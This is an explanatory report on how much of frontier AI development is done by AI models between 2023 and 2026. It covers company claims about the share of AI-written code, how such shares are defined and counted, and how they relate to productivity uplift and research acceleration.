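# How much of frontier AI development is done by AI: code, training data, tests and research, 2023–2026

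## What goes into building a frontier model, and what can be measured?

AI R&D automation is the use of AI models to do parts of the research and engineering that produce new AI models. It mainly concerns frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. In 2023, a chatbot could write a few lines of code for an engineer. By mid-2026, Anthropic said its own model, Claude, wrote most of its new code.

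The figures that companies and researchers publish about this change measure different things. Some give the fraction of an output that a model produced, others how much more a person gets done, and a few how much faster a company's AI improves. These figures can differ widely for the same company in the same month because of the way people build models.

### The stages of building a model

Frontier developers disclose little about their methods, so an open project makes a better example. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence's Institute of Foundation Models, documents the development of six models from first data to release. The team published the models with their data, code and training logs. The largest model has about 375 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)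 presents much the same development sequence as more or less standard.

The work starts with software. The K2 Team's 17 code repositories include programs that process and generate text, run the training, test the model and prepare it for use. At a company, engineers propose changes to a shared body of such code. Changes that the company accepts are called merged code. Other people use this code or it goes into a product, unlike drafts and one-off scripts. An earlier model can write this code, look for faults in it and review other people's changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two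 to three days of work.

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For training data, the K2 Team gathered web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, and its pipelines also generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of new text. Training data that a model has written, rewritten or labelled is called synthetic data.

Developers don't always own the models that write their training data. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which may be the developer's own earlier model, a competitor's, or one that anybody can download. A company that trains on text from a competitor's model has used AI to do some of the work, but its own AI did not help build its successor. A model can also supply its own training material. The K2 Team found that its small models tended to fall into repetitive loops, so it added a brief stage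 of training on pairs of better and worse outputs taken from the models' own looping text. A single percentage of "AI-written data" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a text. The K2 flagship was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. This stage uses most of the computing power (compute), so the team settled the main choices beforehand in small experiments. It set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, using a rule fitted across model sizes. It chose the data mix by predicting how each mix would score at full scale. Pretraining produces a base model, which has general language ability but does not yet suit most practical uses.

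Once a large run is under way, people watch it for signs of failure and intervene, often by rule of thumb. AI could help here too, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) found little data on how well it does. In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), OpenAI called its new coding model its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". The fuller quotation in Futurism's *Creation Myth* describes a more modest role, in which the team used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Futurism read this as help with some of the human coders' tasks, which seems right, although debugging a frontier model's training is not a trivial task.

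Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant or agent. Before this stage, the K2 Team trained the model on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, during which it also learned to handle much longer documents. The team then trained five separate versions of the flagship model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a verifier scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Merging the five versions into one took a few minutes. A final round of fine-tuning, which is further training on worked demonstrations, addressed remaining weaknesses. The post-training runs took 13.3 days in all. Earlier models can do a good deal of the work at this stage by writing tasks, producing demonstrations and judging attempts.

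Testing continues throughout development. The K2 Team tested each stage to track progress and catch regressions, and used the results to shape later data and training. Tests of the merged model, for example, showed that it had trouble with unfamiliar formats for running agents. Safety checks came near the end. A model can write test questions, grade answers and read records of what another model did. Anthropic already uses a Claude model to judge whether a Claude coding session succeeded. This is cheap and fast, but the judge comes from the same model family as the model it grades.

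Each of these choices depends on research. Chan and colleagues divide research into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Models have advanced furthest in designing and running experiments. According to Anthropic, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. But Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

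### From pasted snippets to agents

What an earlier model could do at each of these stages changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026, mostly because developers found new ways to connect models to their computers and because the models became more capable. In 2023 an engineer would describe a small problem to a chatbot, then copy the answer into a text editor. Code completion tools removed this step by proposing the next few lines inside the editor as the engineer typed. In both cases a person ran the code, read the error message and decided what to try next.

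A coding agent takes over that loop. It is a language model with tools to read and edit files, run programs, check the results and try again until it finishes the task or gets stuck. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex followed. *Your Robot Dev Team*, an article on the Codex launch from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described code completion as already giving way to tools with more autonomy. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* advised that agents work best with a properly configured environment, reliable tests and clear documentation. An agent that cannot run the tests has no way to find out that its change broke something.

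Anthropic's records show the difference it made when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, even while engineers were pasting in snippets from chatbots. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude gained this ability, and climbed faster in 2026, as agents began to work for long stretches and delegate hours of work to other agents.

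METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and studies how much they speed up developers and AI research, tracks this growth by the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. It usually reports the length at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Anthropic's summary, that length rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the figure was at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what its tasks could measure. Models still fail half the time on tasks of these lengths, and someone has to notice the failures.

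### Share, uplift and acceleration

Three measures of AI's role in AI development can differ widely. The AI-written share is the fraction of some output, such as lines of code, tokens of data or test questions, that a model produced. Uplift is a person's output with AI divided by the same person's output without it. Research acceleration is the factor by which a developer's overall rate of AI progress has risen.

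Suppose an engineer works a 40-hour week. Before AI, she spent 20 hours writing code and 20 hours on other work, such as planning experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. Now an agent writes 90 percent of the lines she merges. If the other work still takes 20 hours, she can finish the same work at most twice as fast, even if writing code no longer takes her any time.

She does not, because the share measures lines of code, not hours of work. She still has to describe each task to the agent, read what comes back, and sometimes reject it. Suppose the code that used to take her 20 hours now takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, and her other 20 hours of work haven't changed. Her old week's work now takes 26 hours and 40 minutes. If she fills the saved time with more of the same mix of work, she gets 1.5 times as much done each week (40 ÷ 26⅔), which is an uplift of 1.5.

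The same 90 percent share could have given a different uplift, depending on how long it took to check the agent's code. If checking had taken as long as writing once did, her uplift would be exactly 1, meaning no gain. If checking had taken no time, her uplift would be 2, because the other 20 hours would remain. If checking had taken longer than writing once did, she would be slower than before.

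If every researcher and engineer at the company had the same uplift of 1.5, the company's AI would still not improve 1.5 times as fast, because testing ideas takes compute and the company would have no more chips than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is only useful when researchers have experiments worth running. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the point more generally, saying that research output rises by less than the uplift on human tasks because labour is only part of research.

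How much less depends on the relative weight given to labour and compute. A rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which both Tadepalli and Kwa (2026) use, makes the rate of progress proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 1.5 gives 1.5 to the power 0.55, or about 1.25. So at the invented company, with its share of 90 percent, workers get 50 percent more done and progress runs about 25 percent faster. Under this rule, progress would double only at an uplift of about 3.5. The exponents are estimates that other researchers could reasonably dispute.

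A further difficulty is that real companies' compute keeps growing, and Kwa estimates that it triples every year. A developer's progress can therefore speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing the work, and any estimate of AI's contribution has to separate out these other causes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that more automation may also produce no acceleration, because a developer may need it just to keep up its existing pace.

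Even one person's uplift can be measured in ways that give different results, because people change what they do when AI speeds up some tasks. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests (proposed code changes), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer keeps the same split of hours and now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day, up from four of each. The original tasks would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 33 percent. The new set of tasks takes eight hours but would have taken 12 without AI, a gain of 50 percent. If the engineer divides the time sensibly, the gain in value lies between these figures. In a more extreme version, where a pull request falls from five hours to one, the gains are 67 percent on old tasks, 124 percent in value and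 200 percent on new tasks.

Researchers need to separate speed uplift, which is how much faster a person does given tasks, from value uplift, which is how much more the person's total work is worth. Speed uplift is usually higher, because people tend to judge it by their current tasks, including some they took up only because AI made them quick. For this reason, METR (2026) tried to ask about value when it surveyed 349 technical workers. In its example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. AI may speed up that task enormously, but without AI the researcher might never have thought the dashboard worth building.

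### Who needs the numbers

Forecasters want these measurements because a developer whose models speed up its own research could reach new capabilities sooner than past trends suggest. Companies have also written them into their safety policies. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as before and AI is a plausible cause. Governments may have to decide what developers must report and how much human involvement to require.

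The records that would best answer these questions, such as logs of code changes and internal productivity data, belong to the companies. METR had access to some of them for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on the figures developers choose to announce, most commonly the share of code written by AI.

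## How much of their code do AI developers say AI writes?

Google has published the longest series of figures for the share of its code that AI writes. Its chief executive, Pichai (2024), gave the first in prepared remarks for an earnings call. Two more appear in transcripts from Google's parent company, Alphabet: *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025) and *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). An excerpt on Amplenote includes a remark from a podcast, and Computer Weekly reported a figure from the February 2026 earnings call. The highest figure, 75 percent, comes from a statement on 22 April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

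Other companies have given fewer numbers, and often less formally. Anthropic gave its numbers in a report on how it uses Claude. Most of the others come from a Fortune article, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their* (Nolan, 2026), which collected remarks from engineers and executives.

| Date | Company | Figure as stated | Speaker and setting | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
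| October 2024 | Google | "more than a quarter of all new code" | Sundar Pichai, chief executive, earnings call | Pichai |
| April 2025 | Google | "well over 30%" of checked-in code | Pichai, earnings call | Alphabet |
| June 2025 | Google | "around 30% of code now uses AI-generated suggestions" | Pichai, podcast interview | Amplenote |
| October 2025 | Google | "nearly half of all code generated by AI" | Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer, earnings call | Alphabet |
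| February 2026 | Google | "About 50% of our code is written by coding agents" | Ashkenazi, earnings call | Computer Weekly |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% of new code, subject to engineers' approval | Pichai, company statement | EconoTimes |
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | "low single digits" of merged code | Company report, published in 2026 | Anthropic |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | 100% of his own code, "pretty much 100%" elsewhere in the company | Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code, post on X | Nolan |
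| January 2026 | Anthropic | 70% to 90% company-wide | Spokesperson, press statement | Nolan |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | "more than 80%" of merged code | Company report | Anthropic |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | "100%, I don't write code anymore" | "Roon", a pseudonymous researcher, post on X | Nolan |
| April 2025 | Microsoft | About 30% of code | Satya Nadella, chief executive | Nolan |

### Google

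Google's stated figure for AI's share of its new code tripled in 18 months, but the wording changed over that time, from code that AI generates, to code that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions", to code that agents write. Pichai treated the first two as the same statistic. The figures were also rough, and most were spoken. Six weeks after telling investors that the share was well over 30 percent, Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was around 30 percent "or whatever it is", then turned to a different measure, which he called the most important.

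Google's figures are hard to trust as a detailed record of how the share grew. Ashkenazi, Google's finance chief, put it at nearly half in October 2025 and about half in February 2026. Less than three months later, the figure was 75 percent. Such a jump is possible, since coding agents were improving quickly and Anthropic's engineers also began to merge far more code in early 2026. But in February Ashkenazi may have been repeating a figure from the autumn, or counting only code written by agents and not code completion. When Pichai compared the new figure with the previous autumn's in April, he did not mention February's.

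Ashkenazi used the percentage both times to support an argument about costs. In October 2025, an analyst asked her where Alphabet could find savings to absorb its growing infrastructure costs, and she gave AI's share of code as an example of productivity. In February she said AI helped engineers do more "with the current footprint", which Computer Weekly took to suggest that Alphabet did not need more software developers. She did not explain in either answer how Google had calculated the percentage.

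Since April 2026, Google has put more weight on measures other than the share of its code that AI writes. In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) described engineers directing autonomous groups of agents and building faster, but gave no share. Three months later, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) again gave no share, but said a team working on the Chrome browser was on track to finish a two-year project in three months. He was promoting Antigravity, Google's platform for building software with agents, which had more than 2.4 million weekly users.

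By October, Pichai was openly playing down the percentage. According to *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026), he said that it had lost its relevance at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality. *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that he judges AI-written code by its rollbacks, the changes that engineers have to undo. *谷歌CEO最新访谈* (龙), a Chinese account of the same interview, reports that the rollback rate fell by about a third in the four weeks after Google launched its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon. It also reports a 30 percent rise in what it literally calls "code sales", presumably a garbled reference to the amount of code that engineers produced.

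Pichai has a point, because a share that has reached 75 percent can rise by only another third, however much the tools improve, and it never measured code quality. The rollback rate is related to quality, but a before-and-after comparison over four weeks cannot separate the new model's effect from other changes at the company, and the published accounts give a relative fall without the underlying rate. The share at least has a starting value and several later ones to compare. On 21 October, EconoTimes was still using the April figure.

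### Anthropic

According to Nolan's article, Cherny had written no code himself for more than two months, and had submitted 49 pull requests in two days, all written by Claude. He said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code in the rest of Anthropic. A spokesperson said the company-wide range was 70 to 90 percent, and that Claude Code had written about 90 percent of its own code. The spokesperson's range is the better guide to the company, because Cherny runs the team that builds Claude Code, and his colleagues there are likely to be among its heaviest users.

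The May 2026 figure of more than 80 percent is firmer, because Anthropic defined it as a share of lines merged into production code. The company notes that its leaders have also publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but that this includes scripts and experimental code. The May figure falls within January's range of 70 to 90 percent, so the share could have risen, fallen or stayed the same between the two months. The rise is much clearer over a longer period, with Claude's share of merged code going from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025 to more than 80 percent 15 months later.

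Anthropic, unlike Google, has also published figures over time for the amount of code each person merges. The amount was flat from 2021 to 2024. It was about 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times in the second.

The report is inconsistent about the baseline for the eightfold rise. Its introduction compares 2026 with 2021 to 2025, while its body compares 2026 with 2024. Output was already climbing in 2025, so including that year would raise the average, and eight times that average would be a larger increase. The comparison with 2024 fits the quarterly series better and is safer to use.

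Most of the code Claude writes at Anthropic adds to the company's earlier output rather than replacing lines that engineers used to write. Suppose a typical engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all written by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, the same engineer merges 800 lines a day, of which Claude has written at least 640. At most 100 of those 640 lines can have replaced lines the engineer used to write, so the other 540 are additional.

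The remaining lines, up to 160 a day, are also more than the engineer merged in 2024. People at Anthropic aren't necessarily typing more, because the company says that it fails to identify some of Claude's lines and that the remainder includes code generated by other software. Still, a share above 80 percent is compatible with very different changes in human work. A company could reach the same share if its total output stayed constant and people wrote a fifth of what they used to.

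Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Staff also use Claude to build exploratory tools and to do long-postponed cleanup of old code. This work has some value, but probably less per line than the work engineers chose to do when every line took them time to write.

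Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It says it does not reward employees for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to inflate the count. More code also means more to check, and Anthropic says human review has become a new bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can merge.

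Volume has also grown outside Anthropic. GitHub, the platform that hosts much of the world's software, recorded roughly one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. A commit can contain one line or thousands, so this figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta

At OpenAI, "Roon" spoke only for himself, and the company gave no percentage when it described GPT‑5.3‑Codex as helping to create itself. OpenAI's fullest public data are in its 2026 paper on the use of Codex, which reports how much people use the agent and how many tokens it produces for them, but not what share of the company's code it writes. Codex's token output for the median OpenAI researcher rose more than 50-fold between November 2025 and June 2026.

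That is a far steeper rise than in Anthropic's merged code, which grew about threefold per person over much the same period. The two companies may differ, but most of the gap is probably due to measuring tokens rather than merged code. An agent's output can include plans, commands, explanations and failed attempts, as well as code that is eventually merged. A researcher who has five agents try five approaches and keeps one generates many more tokens but no more finished code. A researcher who hardly used Codex in November could also reach a fiftyfold increase because the starting point was so low. The paper is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers now delegate much more to agents, but its figures can't be used to work out what percentage of their code AI writes.

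Nolan cites Nadella's April 2025 figure of 30 percent for Microsoft, and a similar one from the software company Salesforce, to illustrate that the share of code written by AI is much lower outside the leading AI labs. But Nadella's figure was nine months old when the article appeared. Google's figure was only a little higher in April 2025, and it had reached about half by the following winter. Some of the contrast between Microsoft and the labs may be due to the age of Microsoft's figure.

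Meta's figure is a target, so it doesn't show what the company achieved. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Meta aimed for levels similar to Google's by the middle of 2026. Meta's internal goal was reportedly for 65 percent of its engineers to use AI for more than 75 percent of the code they commit. If every engineer committed the same amount, Meta could meet this goal with AI involved in about half of its code (0.65 × 0.75 ≈ 0.49).

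All these figures come from American companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the leading Chinese developers, do not seem to have published comparable ones.

### A steep rise, mostly reported by sellers

Google and Anthropic, the two developers with figures for several dates, both report a steep rise in the share of their code that AI writes, now 75 percent at Google and 80 percent at Anthropic. The two figures are not directly comparable because the companies count different things. Google's covers all the software its engineers maintain, including Search, YouTube and Android, so it is weak evidence about the much smaller group that builds Gemini. Anthropic's also covers its products, but a larger part of the company's engineering goes into developing and running models, so its figure is more relevant to how much of AI development is done by AI.

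Nearly all the companies in the table also sell coding tools, including Anthropic (Claude Code), OpenAI (Codex), Google (Antigravity) and Microsoft (GitHub Copilot), so reporting a high share of AI-written code advertises their products. Nolan notes that people in the industry have a motive to talk up their own tools, and the most striking claims in her article come from individuals posting on social media.

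The figures still have some value as evidence. Google gave several of its numbers to investors, and a company that misleads investors risks legal trouble, though "AI-generated" is a loose enough term to allow generous counting. Companies' internal practices are also evidence. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* reports, citing Business Insider, that some employees of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, are allowed to use Anthropic's Claude Code. Google gains no publicity from letting its researchers use a competitor's product, so it most likely does so because they find it useful. This supports the claim that AI does a lot of the coding at these labs, but not any particular percentage.

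Evidence from outside the AI developers is more limited and concerns other programmers. According to Nolan, a study published in *Science* in January 2026 found that AI had written about 29 percent of Python functions on GitHub from the United States, and a lower share of those from other countries. Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals who wrote code or managed developers. EconoTimes reports that they estimated, on average, that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. Unlike the *Science* study, which examined the code itself, Sonar's survey relied on people's estimates and included code that AI had only helped with. Both make it plausible that AI writes a substantial share of code well beyond the companies that sell the tools, but neither can confirm the figures that Google and Anthropic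 give for their own code.

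## What do these percentages count?

The AI-written share of a company's code depends on what unit is counted, which code is included, who gets credit for a line that both a model and a person worked on, and how to treat files that neither wrote. Companies rarely publish these choices along with the percentage, although some choices can change it by tens of percentage points.

The unit can be a character, a line, a commit or a pull request. Counting characters or lines measures the amount of text, while counting commits or pull requests gives a one-word correction the same weight as a new program. Suppose an agent makes nine commits of ten lines each, and an engineer makes one commit of 910 lines. The agent has made 90 percent of the commits but written 9 percent of the lines.

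The pool is the code in the denominator, which may be merged code alone or may also include one-off scripts and experiments. It is usually limited to new code, though headlines tend to omit this. *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI* (McKenna, 2024) reported Pichai's first figure, which was for new code only. Google had been accumulating code for more than 25 years by then, so AI's share of all its code must have been far smaller.

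The percentages also depend on the rule for giving credit. If a model writes a line and an engineer changes half of it, the credit could go to the model as first author, to the engineer as last editor, or to both in proportion to the characters each wrote. Counts of commits often rely on a note in which the agent names itself as a co-author, so the agent gets credit for the whole commit, however much of it a person wrote.

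Some code is generated by ordinary software rather than by a person or an AI model. For example, a program can turn a short description of a data format into thousands of lines of code that handle it. If a company includes this auto-generated code in the total but credits it to nobody, AI's share goes down.

### Google's formula for code completion

*AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) gives an exact definition of its percentage for one tool, the code completion in Google's internal editor. The percentage is the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions, divided by the sum of those characters and the ones they typed by hand. In June 2024 it was 50 percent, or one accepted character for each typed one. The formula excludes text that engineers copied and pasted. It also ignores later changes, so a suggestion that an engineer accepts and then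 rewrites still counts in full.

Google's team later added pasted text to the denominator, except for whole files and pastes of 1,000 characters or more. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that over four weeks in March 2025, the model's share of characters was 28.7 percent with pasted text and 70.6 percent without it, for the same engineers using the same tool. These figures imply that, of every 100 characters counted when pasted text was included, about 29 came from the model, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting.

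A percentage that measures who writes new text can reasonably leave out pasted code, since nobody composes it. Pasted code belongs in the denominator if the percentage is meant to show where the code in a file came from. But some of that pasted code may itself have come from a chatbot, and this second method lowers AI's share by not counting it as AI-written.

The share can also rise without a better model. When the team changed how the editor stored and reused suggestions so that they appeared sooner, the share that includes pasted text rose by 41 percent of its previous value. Giving the model more relevant context from the engineer's open files raised that share by another 11 percent in a two-week randomized experiment with more than 2,500 engineers in each group.

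Google does not appear to have said whether its 75 percent figure uses either formula. The 2024 formula can't explain Pichai's figures, because it gave 50 percent four months before he told investors "more than a quarter", and 70.6 percent a month before he said "well over 30%". The version with pasted text fits his early figures much better. Neither formula suits agents, because an agent edits files directly and nobody accepts its work a few words at a time. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the figure as the share of new code that AI generates and engineers approve, and Semafor quotes Pichai calling the workflow "truly agentic". Google therefore probably counts agents' code another way. If it changed its method between 2024 and 2026, part of the threefold rise in its share may come from that change.

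### One month's code, three shares

Suppose a company merges 10,000 lines of code in a month. It credits 8,000 to AI, 500 are auto-generated, and engineers typed the other 1,500. The company also produces 20,000 lines of scripts and experiments that it never merges, and AI writes 19,500 of those.

| Code in the pool | Lines by AI | All lines | AI-written share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merged code | 8,000 | 10,000 | 80% |
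| Merged code without auto-generated lines | 8,000 | 9,500 | 84% |
| Merged code, scripts and experiments | 27,500 | 30,000 | 92% |

All three shares are correct. The highest mostly reflects the scripts, which make up two-thirds of the widest pool and may be used once and thrown away. The rule for crediting edited lines could change the result further. If engineers had edited 1,000 of the AI's merged lines and the company credited those lines to the engineers, the AI's share of merged code would fall from 80 to 70 percent.

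Anthropic's "more than 80%" matches the top row of the table, and its leaders' "90% or more" matches the bottom row. Anthropic calls the 80% figure conservative because Claude gets no credit for auto-generated code or for lines missing from the company's records. Its report does not explain how it credits a line that Claude wrote and an engineer then changed.

### Amodei's 90 percent

The choice of pool was also central to a dispute over a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. He did not say whose code he meant or what he would count.

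Six months later, in September, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, that some people thought his prediction had been wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei answered "on many teams" and added that this was not uniform. Articles then reported that AI was writing 90 percent of Anthropic's code.

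Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, disputed this in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, he concluded that AI wrote around 90 percent of merged lines on a minority of teams and about 50 percent across the company. He counted merged lines because that is what people usually mean when they talk about how much code an engineer has written. He included code that nobody would have written without AI, as long as it was the sort of work an employee might do, but excluded synthetic data and the code that models produce during their own training. For a broader count of all code that was at all useful, he thought AI's share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50.

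Greenblatt objected more to Amodei's claim that his forecast had come true than to the missed forecast itself. Amodei had qualified the claim, but not clearly enough to stop journalists from repeating the unqualified version, and he had an incentive to suggest that his prediction was right and that AI was progressing quickly. Greenblatt advised against trusting Amodei's offhand remarks much, even on simple factual questions. He asked Anthropic to publish a precisely defined figure, for example in a system card, which describes a new model and its tests. Anthropic's figure for May 2026 largely meets that request.

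Amodei has a reasonable defense. He corrected himself in the same exchange, and Greenblatt accepts that someone who read the surrounding conversation carefully could have got roughly the right idea. The wider count is a real quantity, and the original prediction did not rule it out. Greenblatt's 50 percent is also less certain than it looks, since he presents it as his current understanding, not as a measurement from company records.

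Still, Greenblatt has the better argument about what Amodei told Benioff in October. A result on many teams doesn't make the statement true of the whole company, and if Amodei was counting one-off scripts, he didn't say so. The month before, he had given a range that started at 70 percent.

At Anthropic, at least, Amodei's forecast seems to be coming true later than he predicted, but it doesn't look wildly wrong. Greenblatt guessed that, on a reasonable definition, it would come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026. In month 14, Anthropic's share of merged code was above 80 percent, and adding the missed lines and removing the auto-generated ones could have brought it close to 90. The forecast did much worse as a prediction about all professional programming, which is how many people understood it.

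### The lines that Claude gets no credit for

With output at eight times its 2024 level and Claude's share at 80 percent, the lines not credited to Claude come to 1.6 times the 2024 total (8 × 0.2). The two gaps in the count, Claude's unrecorded lines and auto-generated code, could explain the excess over the 2024 total without being very large. If engineers now type as many lines as they merged in 2024, the gaps would have to account for 0.6 times the 2024 total, or 7.5 percent of all the lines merged now. If they type half as many, the gaps would have to account for about 14 percent. Auto-generated code at 5 percent of merged lines, as in the example above, would supply 0.4 times the 2024 total. Claude's unrecorded lines, such as code an engineer pastes in from a chat window, could make up the rest. Anthropic does not publish the size of either gap, so it is unclear from its figures whether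 its engineers type more or less than they did in 2024.

AI's share of the code can rise a long way even if people write as much as before. If an engineer types 100 lines every day and an agent adds another 100, AI's share is 50 percent. If the agent adds 400 lines, the share is 80 percent, and if it adds 900, the share is 90 percent. Going from 80 to 90 percent this way means doubling the total, from 500 lines a day to 1,000, and some of that growth may only be wordier code.

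### Counting AI's work on GitHub

Outsiders can't inspect the private code of Google or Anthropic, but they can search public GitHub projects for the marks that agents leave on their work. In early 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits at about 4 percent, though only as an example of the data available to researchers. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 5 February, had already given the same figure for public commits and forecast a share of more than 20 percent by the end of the year. The two figures may well have the same origin.

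Most newer counts use pull requests. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) tracks 30 agents through their public marks, and Amplifying updated one of its samples on 1 December. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), an annual report on activity on the platform, uses internal data. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) gives the main results.

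| Date | What the source counted | Share from agents | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | Public commits | 4%, Claude Code only | O'Laughlin and colleagues |
| March 2026 | Pull requests on GitHub | 17% | Rojas |
| September 2026 | Pull requests on GitHub | More than 40% | Rojas |
| October 2026 | Public pull requests in 32 programming languages | 30.1% | Amplifying |
| Up to 31 October 2026 | Sample of 1,805 recent public pull requests | 21%, of which Claude Code 19.4 points | Amplifying |
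| 1 December 2026 | Sample of 1,990 recent public pull requests | 17.8% | Amplifying |

The autumn figures range from 17.8 percent to more than 40 percent, mostly, it seems, because they cover different pools of pull requests and detect agents in different ways. GitHub counts every pull request whose first draft came from an agent it could detect, and it can use internal records that outsiders don't have. Amplifying relies on public marks. Its two samples don't show that agents' share is falling, because chance alone could move each result by about two percentage points, and the most recent pull requests at a given moment may not be typical of the month.

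These counts also don't show whether the SemiAnalysis forecast came true, because it was about commits. Amplifying found 3 million public commits by Claude Code in one week in late October, but calculating a share requires the total number of public commits, and even the published totals for the whole platform differ widely. Anthropic's report gives roughly one billion commits for 2025. GitHub's latest report, according to Rojas, gives 12.9 billion for the year to September 2025. The smaller number may be a count of pushes, which are uploads that can each contain several commits, because an article by GitHub's Williams has almost the same figure in its title, *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*.

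GitHub's data support the point that people can keep working as much as before while AI's share rises. Agents opened 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March, and their share of all pull requests rose from 17 to 40 percent. These figures imply that pull requests with no detected agent also rose, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. If that number had stayed level, the agents' share in September would have been about 55 percent. Some of the increase in pull requests with no detected agent is presumably work by agents that GitHub failed to detect.

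Counts based on marks probably miss a lot of AI-written code. Amplifying notes that Claude Code's marks disappear when a project squashes several commits into one, that work with the command-line version of Codex leaves no public mark, and that code written with AI inside an editor usually appears under the person's own name. Labelling also changes over time. The coding tool Cursor's mark appeared on almost no commits before February 2026 and then on about a million a month through the spring, so its apparent growth partly reflects a new labelling policy.

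Amplifying's report mixes automatically updated numbers with older text. For example, it describes a rise in Claude Code's weekly pull requests from 18,800 to 1.6 million as about twentyfold, but the rise is 85-fold.

Statistical detection can estimate AI's share of code without relying on marks. Researchers train a classifier on code known to come from people and code known to come from a model, then apply it to code of unknown origin. The study in *Science* that put AI's share of American Python functions at about 29 percent used this method. The estimate's accuracy depends on how often the classifier correctly flags AI code (*d*) and how often it wrongly flags human code (*f*). If the true share is *s*, the classifier will flag a share equal to *s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *f*.

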